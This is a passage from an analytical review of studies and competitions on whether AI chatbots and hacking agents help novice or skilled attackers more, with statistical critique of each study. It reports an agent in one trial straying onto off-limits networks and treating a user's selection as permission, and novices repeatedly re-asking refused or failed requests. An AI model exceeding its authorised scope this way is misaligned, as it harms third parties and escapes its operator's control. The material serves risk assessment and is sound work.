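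For hacking, these studies provide stronger evidence that knowledge helps people direct an agent and recover from its failures than that it helps them check a finished result. Most of the checking concerned whether code was good enough to keep, which an attacker often doesn't care about. A CTF also supplies the goal and confirms success. If the agent is strong enough to solve the challenge, a CTF may be more like the students' tic-tac-toe game, where skill stopped mattering, than like ordinary work with Claude Code.

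## Controlled hacking trials with novices and skilled participants

Controlled trials of AI in hacking and other security work usually find that novices gain more than skilled people. In the hacking trials, though, the difference could be due to chance. The clearest result comes from people who defend computer systems. Nearly all of these trials tested chatbots or other assistants. No published randomised trial seems to have given hacking agents to both novices and experts and compared their gains.

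### Meta's study of experts and novices

Meta ran an early study of this kind for *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, to find out how much its Llama 3 405B model would help an attacker. First, 31 security experts and 31 novices spent an hour attacking a practice system with search engines but no AI. They then spent an hour on a different system of similar difficulty, and Meta encouraged them to use Llama as a chatbot. Meta counted how many phases of the attack people completed and how long each phase took.

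With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases than they did without AI and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and took just under two minutes less. None of these differences was significant, and no novice completed a whole attack in either hour.

Practice could have produced this apparent skill-levelling even if Llama helped nobody. Everyone worked without AI first, so anything they learned in the first hour could help them in the second, and novices had more to learn. If an hour's practice lets novices complete 22% more phases and makes no difference to experts, novices will seem to have gained from AI. Meta could have checked this with a control group that spent both hours without AI, or by letting a random half of the participants use Llama first.

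The two practice systems also differed. If the early phases of the second one were easier, novices would have benefited more, because they spent most of their time on those phases. Other problems may have made Llama look worse than it was. Meta notes that some participants may have had to rush the second hour because of meetings, and that some were reluctant to interrupt the chatbot's long answers in front of observers.

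Llama was also a weak hacker by current standards. In a separate test, Meta had it attempt a simulated ransomware attack on its own 85 times, and it never managed to exploit a weakness. One of the experts said it was good at evaluating possible next steps but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". A model like that can help people start an attack, which experts can already do, but it can't help anyone much with the hard steps.

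### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a much stronger study from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave cybersecurity challenges to 157 people. Half had access to AI, and half were in control groups without it. Each person worked either with AI or without it, so improvement from practice on the first challenge couldn't be mistaken for a benefit of AI, as it could in Meta's study.

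To find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts, RAND recruited novices and a more skilled tier of "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial can show whether AI narrows the gap between beginners and people with solid technical skills, but not how much it helps professional hackers, because it had no expert tier.

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses. They formed three attack chains, each with a series of questions to answer. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges. The AI models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the attacks themselves.

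Access to AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND says its uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant and calls its evidence that novices gained more "limited".

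### How strong the evidence for levelling is

The 13-point gap between the two gains is the result that matters most for skill-levelling. RAND's summary includes no margin of error for it and doesn't break down the sample by skill, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the 157 participants were spread evenly over the four combinations of skill and AI access, with about 39 people in each, and about 30% of people completed the chain. The standard error of the success rate in one group would be

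√(0.3 × 0.7 / 39) ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points

The gap depends on the success rates of all four groups, which doubles its standard error to about 15 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −16 to +42 points, so novices might have gained far more than technical participants, or about 16 points less. Under the same assumptions, a trial would need about 1,560 people, ten times as many as RAND had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points.

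The gap also comes from only one of the three chains. The harder chains provide almost no evidence about who gains more, because of the floor effect. In the five-step attack model described earlier, novices gain more on short or easy attacks, and experts gain more on long or hard ones. That model would predict an 18-point gain for novices on the easiest chain even if skilled people gained more on difficult attacks. There may also be a ceiling effect, if most technical participants could already complete the easiest chain without help.

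The speed figures are harder to interpret because they cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. Novices with AI took about 45% as long as novices without it, a speed-up of 2.2, while technical participants with AI took about 71% as long as those without it. If only the quickest novices completed a challenge without AI, but some slower ones also completed it with AI, the slower novices would raise the AI group's average time, and the true speed-up would be larger than 2.2. Few people finished most of the challenges, and neither speed-up was statistically significant.

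Safeguards in the AI models also affected the results. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the benefit of commercial chatbots with their safeguards in place, and an attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more. Refusals could also affect the comparison by skill, because a technical participant might find the missing answer in a manual or through a search engine, while a novice might be stuck.

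RAND's result is thus weak evidence for skill-levelling, the view that chatbots help less skilled people more. It agrees with most workplace studies of assistants, but it would not persuade someone who already doubted this view. It may also have little relevance to current AI, since Sperisen and colleagues later found that an agent could solve all the same challenges with little guidance.

### Help with starting and help with finishing

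RAND found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some of the basic skills they lacked, or the motivation to keep going. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve people's chances throughout the attack.

This could explain why technical participants gained less. They already knew how to set up their tools and interpret the first results, so they didn't need help to start. After that, both tiers faced steps on which the chatbots were less useful. If this is right, AI narrows the gap between the tiers early in an attack but leaves most of it in place later.

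However, gains can be largest at the start even if AI helps throughout, because fewer people reach each later question and so fewer can benefit. The invented example in the table has five questions, and novices without AI have a 40% chance of answering each one they reach. Execution uplift raises that chance to 55% on every question. Onboarding uplift raises it to 70% on the first question and leaves it at 40% on the rest.

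| Share of all novices who answer | Without AI | With execution uplift | With onboarding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Question 2 | 16% | 30% | 28% |
| Question 3 | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| Question 4 | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| Question 5 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

In both cases the gain in percentage points is largest on the first question and then shrinks. With execution uplift, however, novices with AI are 1.4 times as likely as those without it to answer the first question and almost five times as likely to answer the last. With onboarding uplift, the ratio is 1.75 on every question. Researchers can therefore use the ratios to tell the two apart. They can also compare success rates on each question among the people who reached it, provided they account for the weaker novices who got that far only because of AI.

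Onboarding uplift alone adds few complete attacks, because most people still fail at the later steps. In the example, it raises the share of novices who finish from 1% to less than 2%. But a novice who gets past the first steps may stay interested, practise and come back with more skill, which an eight-hour trial can't measure. RAND advises security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. It also recommends that future studies concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

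### Reading unfamiliar programs

Before attackers can exploit a weakness in a program, they often have to reverse engineer it, which means working out what it does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI affects reverse engineering among 24 novices and 24 experts. The novices had about two years of experience on average, so they were not beginners, and the experts had about six.

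Each participant analysed two CTF-style programs, one with AI and one without. The researchers randomised both the order of the programs and which one came with AI, which avoids the main flaw in Meta's study. The AI models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could click on a piece of code and ask for a summary, clearer names or possible weaknesses, or type questions into a chat box. They could read the code but not run it.

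Afterwards they explained in writing how to obtain the flag, and the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. Dividing that score by the time taken measures how quickly people understood the program. Novices roughly doubled their rate with AI, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (p = 0.03). Experts averaged about 0.08 over the two programs, and their marginal improvement with AI was not statistically significant.

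Basque and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that AI brings novices up to the level of experts, because they rely largely on separate significance tests for the two groups. The novices' p-value implies a standard error of very roughly 0.016 points per minute. If the experts' standard error was similar, the difference between the two groups' gains would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, even if the experts gained nothing. The researchers also found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference.

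The fastest and slowest results also suggest that a gap remained between novices and experts. Novices made up five of the ten people who understood their program fastest with AI, and nine of the ten slowest. Some novices apparently did as well as good experts, while others got very little from the same AI.

The results for individual pieces of code may explain why experts gained so little overall. With AI, they spent much less time on four pieces that used well-known algorithms, which the models could recognise at once, but far longer on two pieces that the researchers had written for the study. They seem to have spent the time they saved on routine code on the unusual parts, without understanding the program any faster.

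The AI's mistakes were rare but time-consuming. Three participants reported a weakness that didn't exist after the AI suggested it, and each spent more than three times the average time on the relevant code. Participants who more often asked the AI to look for weaknesses tended to understand the program less well. Bad suggestions may have misled them, or people who were already confused may have been more likely to ask.

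The study is also one of the few to test AI expertise. People who often used AI for reverse engineering did no better with it than people who seldom did (p = 0.25). This is weak evidence against Anthropic's argument that skill with AI now matters most, because participants used ready-made functions for 1,442 of their 1,517 requests and the chat box for only 75. Their task left little room for skilled prompting and was very different from directing an agent for hours.

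### Microsoft's trials with defenders

Microsoft has tested its AI assistant, Copilot for Security, on much larger groups of novices and professionals, though in defence rather than attack. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials. The first, in October 2023, had 149 novices with basic IT skills. The second, in December 2023 and January 2024, had 147 professionals, most with at least five years of experience. In each trial, a randomly chosen half of the participants were given the assistant.

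Participants investigated two simulated attacks, one involving ransomware and the other financial fraud through a hijacked email account. They answered multiple-choice questions about what the attackers' scripts did, what had happened and how to respond. They also wrote a summary, which a language model graded by counting how many of 15 key facts it included.

| Average result | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
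|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' answers, out of 15 | 7.15 | 9.67 | 2.52 |
| Professionals' answers, out of 15 | 9.07 | 9.74 | 0.67 |
| Novices' key facts, out of 15 | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.72 |
| Professionals' key facts, out of 15 | 4.67 | 6.95 | 2.28 |

On the multiple-choice questions, AI almost closed the gap between novices and professionals, from 1.92 points to 0.07. Novices with AI scored higher than professionals without it. The 1.85-point difference between the two groups' gains is unlikely to be due to chance. The professionals' p-value of 0.04 implies a standard error of about 0.33 points for their gain. Even if the novices' standard error were twice as large, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

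These were separate trials, so the novices and professionals differed in more than skill, and the product may have changed between trials. Edelman and colleagues also excluded people who scored worse than random guessing, which could bias the results because AI affects who scores that badly. Many novices without AI seem to have given up and guessed. Excluding the lowest scorers among them would raise the average score without AI and make the assistant look less helpful to novices than it was, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain the levelling.

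A more serious concern is that the questions closely matched what the assistant was built to do, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge. In real work, an analyst first has to decide what needs investigating, and experience may matter most in that step. The trial also took away the professionals' usual tools, which may have lowered their scores without AI and exaggerated how much they gained from it.

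The written summaries are weaker evidence. Without AI, novices included more key facts than professionals, so the count can't be a good measure of expertise. Professionals may have written more concisely. People with the assistant could paste in its summary unchanged, and the grader did not check for unsupported claims. Someone who pasted in the whole text could therefore score better than someone who cut it down to what mattered.

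After adjusting for accuracy, AI saved the two groups a similar share of their time, 25.9% for novices and 23.1% for professionals. The adjustment matters because novices who give up finish quickly. Before adjustment, novices with AI finished only about 5 minutes sooner than those without it, although they believed they had saved 38 minutes. AI made professionals 26% slower on the questions about how to respond, possibly because these questions were quick to answer and the assistant often took more than 20 seconds to open.

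The trials give good reason to think that an assistant can narrow a skill gap in security when participants are given the evidence and the questions, but an attacker has to find the evidence and decide what to ask.

### Trials in which people direct agents

Randomised trials of security agents have begun to appear, but they don't yet show whether novices or experts benefit more. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps analysts sort emails reported by staff as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many genuine threats per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. These headline figures combine junior and senior analysts, so the two groups' gains can't be compared.

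The closest study in hacking is the November 2026 trial by Yu and colleagues, who gave half of their 40 penetration testers the agent Claude Code, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network. The trial had no true novices. Thirteen of the 20 pairs were in the top two of the four experience categories, and even the least experienced pair had worked on practical projects.

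The researchers gave each security weakness 1 to 8 points for its severity. People with the agent averaged 66 points, compared with 27 for those without it, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Skilled people gained little from the chatbots in the Meta, Basque and Microsoft studies, but in this trial skilled testers with the agent averaged more than twice the score of those without it. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that skilled people may gain more from agents than they did from chatbots.

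Much of the gain may have come from the agent's own work. When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent without a human operator, it scored 76, higher than the average for people who used it. A novice who started the agent and left it alone might have scored about the same. A true novice would probably score close to zero unaided, so the novice's gain could have been nearly twice the testers' 39 points.

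The results differ when measured by progress into the network. The agent alone did not get beyond the outward-facing part, but most of the people who used it did. By this measure, a novice who left the agent to work alone would have gained nothing, while the skilled testers gained 50 percentage points. The trial could therefore look skill-levelling if researchers counted weaknesses and expert-amplifying if they counted people who got inside. However, Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, so another run might have gone further.

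The operators' decisions sometimes determined the outcome. In one session, the agent concluded it had run out of options, but the participant told it to search more widely and the agent eventually gained access. In another, the participant accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. Experience may help people judge when an agent is giving up too early, though two cases are too few to establish that.

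The agent may also have narrowed what skilled people tried. Of the 13 who got inside with its help, 12 used the same entry point. Two people without AI got in by a different route, which nobody with the agent managed to use. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that the agent group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. The best individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with the agent.

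Experienced operators also had trouble controlling the agent. Yu and colleagues told everyone which systems they were allowed to test, but 15 of the 20 people with the agent went outside those limits, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. In one case the agent offered an off-limits network as an option and, when the participant selected it, treated that choice as permission. Criminals have no such limits, but an agent that enters systems its operator never meant to touch could expose the attack.

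## Hacking competitions in which people work with AI

Yu and colleagues studied only penetration testers with practical experience, so their trial couldn't show how much an agent helps a beginner. Competitions attract both beginners and some of the best hackers, in far larger numbers than a trial can recruit. But organisers rarely assign AI at random. People who compete with it have usually chosen to, and they may differ from other competitors in ways that affect their scores.

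### A 24-hour university competition

In a study by the university William & Mary and IBM, Tang and colleagues followed 41 of the 95 people who entered a 24-hour CTF on campus. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never competed before. The 17 challenges were new, so nobody could look up the solutions, and were worth 7,700 points in total. Participants could chat with three of Anthropic's Claude models through an assistant called CTFriend. They ran the suggested commands and submitted the flags themselves.

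Tang and colleagues scored security and AI expertise separately, and counted solving five or fewer security challenges with AI as low AI expertise. The table shows how people with each combination did. The group sizes are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

| Security expertise | AI expertise | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Not given | Generally the highest scores |
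| Low | High | About 11 | 91% solved more than one challenge, and 64% got intermediate or high scores |
| High | Low | 3 | Two of the three solved at most one challenge |
| Low | Low | About 13 | 85% solved at most one challenge |

Among people with little security knowledge, about 10 of 11 with AI expertise solved more than one challenge, compared with about 2 of 13 without it. If AI expertise made no difference, a gap that wide would appear less than once in a thousand studies. However, the study's exact percentages are doubtful because they imply at least 24 people with low security expertise and 16 with low AI expertise, while its list of participants has 22 of each.

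Security knowledge seems to matter too. Eight of the ten highest scorers had entered no more than two earlier competitions, but seven of those eight rated their security knowledge as intermediate or better. It's unclear how much that knowledge helps someone who is bad at using AI, because only three people fitted that description.

The AI score also reflects security practice, so some of the apparent benefit of AI expertise may come from hacking experience. A study could separate the two better by testing people's skill with AI on a task outside security.

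Like Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, this study had no group working without AI, so it can't show who gained most from it. If the people with AI expertise could already solve several challenges without AI, they may have gained less than the people with neither skill.

### How the skilled users worked

Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 chat messages from 38 of the participants. They divided the chats into episodes, each covering one task that a user gave the assistant, and judged whether each task succeeded. Users with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of episodes and those with low AI expertise in 27%.

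These rates leave out episodes with an unclear outcome, a third of those that ended. They also depend on how people divided their work. Someone who splits a challenge into five small requests can record five successes on a challenge that would count as one failure for someone who asked for the whole solution at once. Splitting up the work may be a good habit, but the gap between 62% and 27% probably overstates how much more of the competition the AI experts could solve.

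Participants with more AI experience more often used recognised prompting techniques, most commonly working through a problem with the assistant one step at a time. Some of the least experienced kept a single conversation going for most of the competition and used it for several challenges, although the researchers had told them not to. They also ran into more AI errors and nearly all the refusals. One participant directly asked for a fictional target's social security number, and the model refused. Clumsy wording may also have contributed to the refusals RAND's participants met.

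The person who wrote the challenges reviewed a sample of the chats and found that people with security knowledge helped the assistant by telling it what they thought was going on, which steered it towards a plausible approach, and by passing on the error messages and results that mattered. One strong team, for example, pointed out that a server's slow replies looked deliberate. On harder challenges, people without that knowledge tended to give too little context at the start and then spend a long time refining an approach that could never work.

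Skilled users, however, were no more careful about checking the AI's suggestions. Most participants had said they would want to understand a command before running it, but even the experts usually ran it at once. The median time between a suggestion and the user's next message with the output was 23 seconds, and users rejected less than 1% of the suggested commands and code. This fits the studies of programmers, where knowledge seemed to help people direct an agent more than it helped them check the result. Running commands without checking them may also have been sensible, because a wrong command does little harm in a practice system.

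Strong and weak teams also delegated at different times. The stronger teams often began by asking the assistant to solve whole challenges, then broke the remaining ones into smaller pieces and did more of the work themselves. Weaker teams started with specific questions and increasingly asked vague ones, such as what to try next. The stronger teams may have been collecting easy points first and saving their own effort for challenges the AI couldn't finish.

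### Novices who learned and novices who asked again

Some novices used the assistant as a teacher. One participant, who reported no experience in any area of security, kept asking for explanations and used the answers to give the assistant better tasks. This participant solved several challenges, which they said they couldn't have done without AI, and came second among participants with no experience. They said their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

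Others asked for the answer repeatedly, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". When people on the weakest teams asked the assistant to solve a whole challenge, they followed up with the same request 23% of the time. They usually added no information and stayed in the same conversation, so the failed attempt could influence the next one. Starting a new conversation each time would at least have made the attempts independent.

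It isn't clear how badly this strategy worked. Tang and colleagues write that it succeeded 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for novices, but their appendix defines the same figure as the share of cases that failed. Even if 13% is the success rate, it may be low partly because the challenges were hard for the AI, since people mostly repeat a request after it has failed.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, describes how a computer science student with no hacking experience used an agent framework called CAI over almost a year. It compares the student's results on five challenges from a national competition with the recollections of 29 people who had attempted that competition. The student found that the agent made it easier to get started by providing an overview and a structure for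 the work. It also let the student try many approaches quickly.

This is a single case, and the student was also one of the paper's two authors. She lacked security knowledge but had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems. Many of the 29 had also used AI in their own security work, so they poorly represent people who work without it. The case shows that an agent can help a technically capable beginner get started, but it can't show how much of her progress was due to the agent.

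### What an agent scored alone

Tang and colleagues also ran four agents on the university challenges without human guidance, each with the same three Claude models that participants could use. The best of the 12 combinations scored 4,900 points, which would have placed second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in computing, and its developers had told it only to solve each challenge. Agents had up to three attempts per challenge, and choosing the best of 12 combinations makes the result look stronger, but Claude Code would still have tied for third. An agent won a live competition at Florida State University in November 2025 by 215 points to 205, according to *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026).

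A novice who could install and start the best agent would therefore have beaten almost every team on campus. The prompting skill that seemed valuable in chat would have made little difference, because the agent planned its own work and reacted to the results. AI expertise may thus matter more with assistants than with agents that need few instructions. This would fit the reverse-engineering trial, in which frequent AI users had no clear advantage.

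Security knowledge still helped. The best agent's developers let a person intervene on the five challenges it had failed, and the agent then solved two more. That raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the competition. In one of the two, someone with reverse-engineering experience told the agent to study a program's code instead of trying to run it, because the program needed a screen. The same person supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and later asked the agent to examine more of the code. Anyone with general technical ability could have supplied the file, but the other two interventions required some idea of how such challenges work.

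The extra 800 points may overstate what the person contributed. The developers knew which challenges the agent had failed, they had extra time, and they didn't report giving the agent another attempt alone for comparison. If the figure is about right, an expert working with this agent would score about 16% more than a novice who let it run on its own. The agent would earn most of the points in either case, so novices would gain more points from it than experts, since they would have scored little without it.

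The challenge author's review suggests that knowledge helped more on unusual problems. The hardest challenge in the review involved data from unfamiliar hardware. One team that contributed its own knowledge got much further with the assistant than any of the three agents the author examined. Another team only relayed the task and the output, and got no further than Claude Code.

### NeuroGrid

The agent with the best score on campus had also done well at NeuroGrid, a much larger competition that Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Each team attempted at least one of the same 36 challenges, which covered nine areas of security and four levels of difficulty. Teams entered either an event for AI agents or a separate one for humans only, so the comparison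 didn't control who used AI, though the company calls it the largest controlled comparison of its kind.

The company compared all the teams, then only those near the top of the rankings:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate divided by human-only teams' | AI teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% |

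In the table, the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrinks towards the top of the rankings, as if AI helped weaker teams more, but their advantage in speed grows, as if it helped stronger teams more.

Journalists reported opposite conclusions from the results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* described an advantage for AI teams that was largest among lower-ranked teams and narrowed as skill increased. Mitchell (2026) reported the opposite in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, drawing on a Hack The Box press release that states that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than human-only ones.

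The company also says that AI helped these teams solve more challenges, so their slower times don't mean that it hindered them. As in RAND's trial, the speed figures cover only those who succeeded, so AI can lengthen the average time by letting slower teams finish.

Both trends could also occur without any difference in how much AI helps. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so no AI team could solve more. If the top human teams solved 60% of the challenges on average, even AI teams that solved everything would have a solve rate only about 1.7 times as high. Speed has no such limit, so AI teams could still be much faster.

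### Why the tiers don't compare equally skilled people

The bigger problem is that Hack The Box grouped teams by their final rank within each event, and AI may have affected those ranks. We don't know how any of the AI teams would have done without AI. A top-5% AI team may consist of excellent hackers, or of average hackers with an excellent agent. An excellent hacker whose agent kept crashing could end up among the "early career" teams.

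The people who entered the two events were probably very different. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their company, Alias Robotics, won the AI event with 41 of 45 flags (some challenges had several flags). The company builds CAI, the framework that the Klagenfurt student used, and had developed its own model for hacking. The human-only event was open to anyone. People could also enter alone. In *Neurogrid CTF*, a competitor called diemoeve describes finishing in the top four without a team.

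It is also unclear how much the people on the AI teams did. Hack The Box describes the teams as working with humans "in the loop", but had promoted the event as a contest between autonomous agents. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the entrant who came fifth, calls the human role "purely supervisory". 0ca started the agents, noticed when they stopped and encouraged them to try something else. They captured 38 flags this way, though they worked more interactively with a coding agent on a few challenges. If other teams worked similarly, the rankings of AI teams reflect the quality of their agents more than the skill of their operators.

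Some of the 312% speed advantage at the top may also come from larger budgets, which Hack The Box doesn't adjust for. 0ca began with a free model, which solved eight challenges on six machines, and moved to stronger ones gradually to save money. In hindsight, they would have run several agents on every challenge from the start. A team that could afford this would finish sooner even if its members knew no more about security. Spending doesn't explain everything, though, since participants in the trial by Yu and colleagues who used similar amounts of AI got very different results.

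The top tier on the AI side, 5% of 120 teams, is also only six teams, compared with about 48 in the human-only event. The 312% figure could have been quite different if one or two of those six had not competed.

Some human-only teams may also have used AI. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a competitor who had played for internationally ranked teams, calls rules against AI almost impossible to enforce in open online events. Undeclared use would make the two groups look more alike. If it was more common among top teams, it would also make the AI advantage appear smaller among them. There is no evidence that this happened at NeuroGrid, but the published results can't rule it out.

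### Where the ratio of 3.2 comes from

Many teams in the human-only event seem to have tried a challenge or two and given up. Only 46% of the human-only teams solved anything, compared with about 73% of AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the rates to about 20% and 7% and raises the ratio to about 2.7. The AI teams' larger advantage across the whole field may therefore come mostly from the teams that scored zero. Some of those were beginners whom AI might have helped, but others may have lost interest.

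The method of averaging accounts for the rest of the increase to 3.2. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 40% and 1% of the time. The two ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average about 3.1, even though the AI teams' average solve rate is only 1.3 times that of the human-only teams.

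Ratios and differences also tell different stories about which challenges AI helps with most:

| Challenges | AI teams | Human-only teams | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.2 | 23.5 points |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | 3.4 | 14.2 points |

From very easy to easy challenges, the ratio of the AI teams' solve rate to the human-only teams' rises by half, while the gap in percentage points shrinks by 40%. By Hack The Box's own averages, the ratio peaks at 3.89 on medium challenges and falls to 2.97 on hard ones. A ratio of 3.89 can reflect a small difference in success. If human-only teams solved 2% of medium challenges, for example, the gap would be less than 6 percentage points.

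Hack The Box concludes from this peak that AI helps mid-career staff most and that companies should give it to them first. That confuses the difficulty of a challenge with the skill of the person attempting it. People of any skill level could attempt the medium challenges, so the peak doesn't show which of them gained. For the same reason, it doesn't support CSIS's view that moderately skilled attackers benefit most.

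### Commercial interests and inconsistent figures

Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and in its report it urges companies to buy more of it for staff at every level. A finding that AI replaces skill, or that AI doesn't matter, would be bad for that business. The company does publish results that complicate its message, including three challenges that no AI team solved. But it presents the figures as if each career stage needed its own training plan, though it had no information about anyone's career.

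Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The report gives 87 out of 120 as 73.3%, when it is 72.5%. The press release attributes the 16% solve rate to "top human-only teams", but in the report this is the rate for human-only teams in general. The press release also presents the elite AI teams' speed advantage as "up to 4.1x more output", although these teams solved challenges at only 1.69 times the human rate. Help Net Security reports that AI teams were marginally slower overall, but according to the company's report they were 43% faster.

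The report's claim of "near-parity" among elite teams in coding and reverse engineering is also puzzling, because its ratios for those areas are 2.09 and 2.17. Both are well above the elite average of 1.69, so on these figures AI teams did unusually well in the areas where the report finds human creativity strongest.

### When strong teams choose to use AI

A later competition shows the self-selection more directly. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at its May 2026 event for businesses included an account registered for an AI agent, though only 54 teams in the whole event had one. The company acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents improved anyone's results. Strong teams may be more willing to try new tools. The agent accounts earned less than 5% of the points, and the company's published rules allowed AI only as a "co-pilot", with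 people leading every step.

*The CTF scene is dead* argues that scoreboards increasingly measure how well teams run AI systems, sometimes more than they measure security skill. This resembles Anthropic's claim that the ability to orchestrate AI now separates dangerous attackers from the rest. But the essay adds that competitions aren't a good measure of AI skill either, because most of the necessary software is freely available or easy for an AI to write. If so, AI expertise may be only a temporary advantage, lasting until someone builds it into a tool that anyone can run.

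Competitions can collect better evidence about skill than NeuroGrid did. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an international student competition in which every team used AI. The competition had separate tracks for people with different backgrounds, and teams had to submit their chat logs or a record of what their agents did. Teams that used autonomous agents or a mixed approach completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use than teams that guided the AI throughout. But teams chose their own approach, and the judges gave bonus marks for autonomy, so ambitious programmers had a reason to choose agents.

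An organiser could go further by ranking entrants on their earlier results without AI, then randomly deciding who gets an agent. Yu and colleagues did something similar with 40 testers matched on experience. A trial like RAND's would need roughly 1,560 people to detect a 13-point difference between novices' and skilled people's gains, and NeuroGrid was not far from that number, with 1,078 active teams.

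## Tests of hacking agents given little skilled direction

Researchers can give an agent a plain instruction, leave it to attack a practice system and record how far it gets. This tells them something about novices and experts without recruiting either. If the agent succeeds with an instruction anyone could have written, a novice who can start it should get about the same result. An expert who could already complete the task has little to gain from using the agent for it.

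A formula makes the argument more exact. Suppose novices succeed at a task n of the time without AI, and the agent alone succeeds a of the time. A share s of novices get the agent running and leave it to work, while the rest fall back on their own ability. The novices' average uplift is then

s × (a − n)

Experts can gain at most the difference between their success rate without AI and 100%. Suppose experts succeed 60% of the time without AI, while novices succeed 5% of the time without AI and 90% of the time when they can run the agent. Experts can then gain at most 40 percentage points, and novices gain 85 if all of them can run the agent. Novices would still gain more on average if only about half of them could run it, however well the experts use theirs.

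The argument is much weaker for tasks that almost nobody can do unaided. If experts also start at 5%, they could gain up to 95 points, so the agent's success doesn't show which group would gain more.

### RAND's follow-up with an agent

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for the whole set were less than $20. Aguirre and colleagues found that nearly everyone in the human trial had failed the harder attack chains, with or without a chatbot.

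The models had improved since that trial, and they now ran the commands themselves. We can't tell how much each change contributed. Both models were publicly available, so the result didn't depend on a restricted system such as Mythos Preview.

On the harder chains, the technically trained participants started near zero, as novices did, so an agent that solves everything would lift both groups by almost 100 points. Novices would gain clearly more only on challenges where skilled people started ahead. The phrase "within reach of novices" in the study's title therefore does not necessarily mean that novices gain most. The human trial also had no expert tier, so the success rate of professional hackers on these challenges, e in the formula, is unknown.

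The researchers ran the agent themselves and didn't randomly assign novices to work with or without it, so RAND's conclusion that people with no security expertise can now solve the challenges rests on assumptions.

Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help. Someone also had to deal with stalled processes, which takes some general technical ability but no security knowledge. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution. A novice who doesn't know that might give up when the agent stalls, as one of Yu and colleagues' experienced testers did.

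RAND's summary doesn't include a success rate over repeated runs, but this matters less than it might seem. An agent that solved a challenge only half the time would succeed at least once in three tries 88% of the time, and a novice could afford to try again at these prices. The reported times and costs call for more caution, because one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target, while an attacker usually has to start from scratch. RAND presents this finding as a danger for organisations that clean up incompletely after an intrusion.

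A fairly small trial could test the claim about novices, because an agent this capable should produce a very large average gain. If 16 of 20 novices succeeded with it and only 1 of 20 without it, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that difference.

### Whole networks

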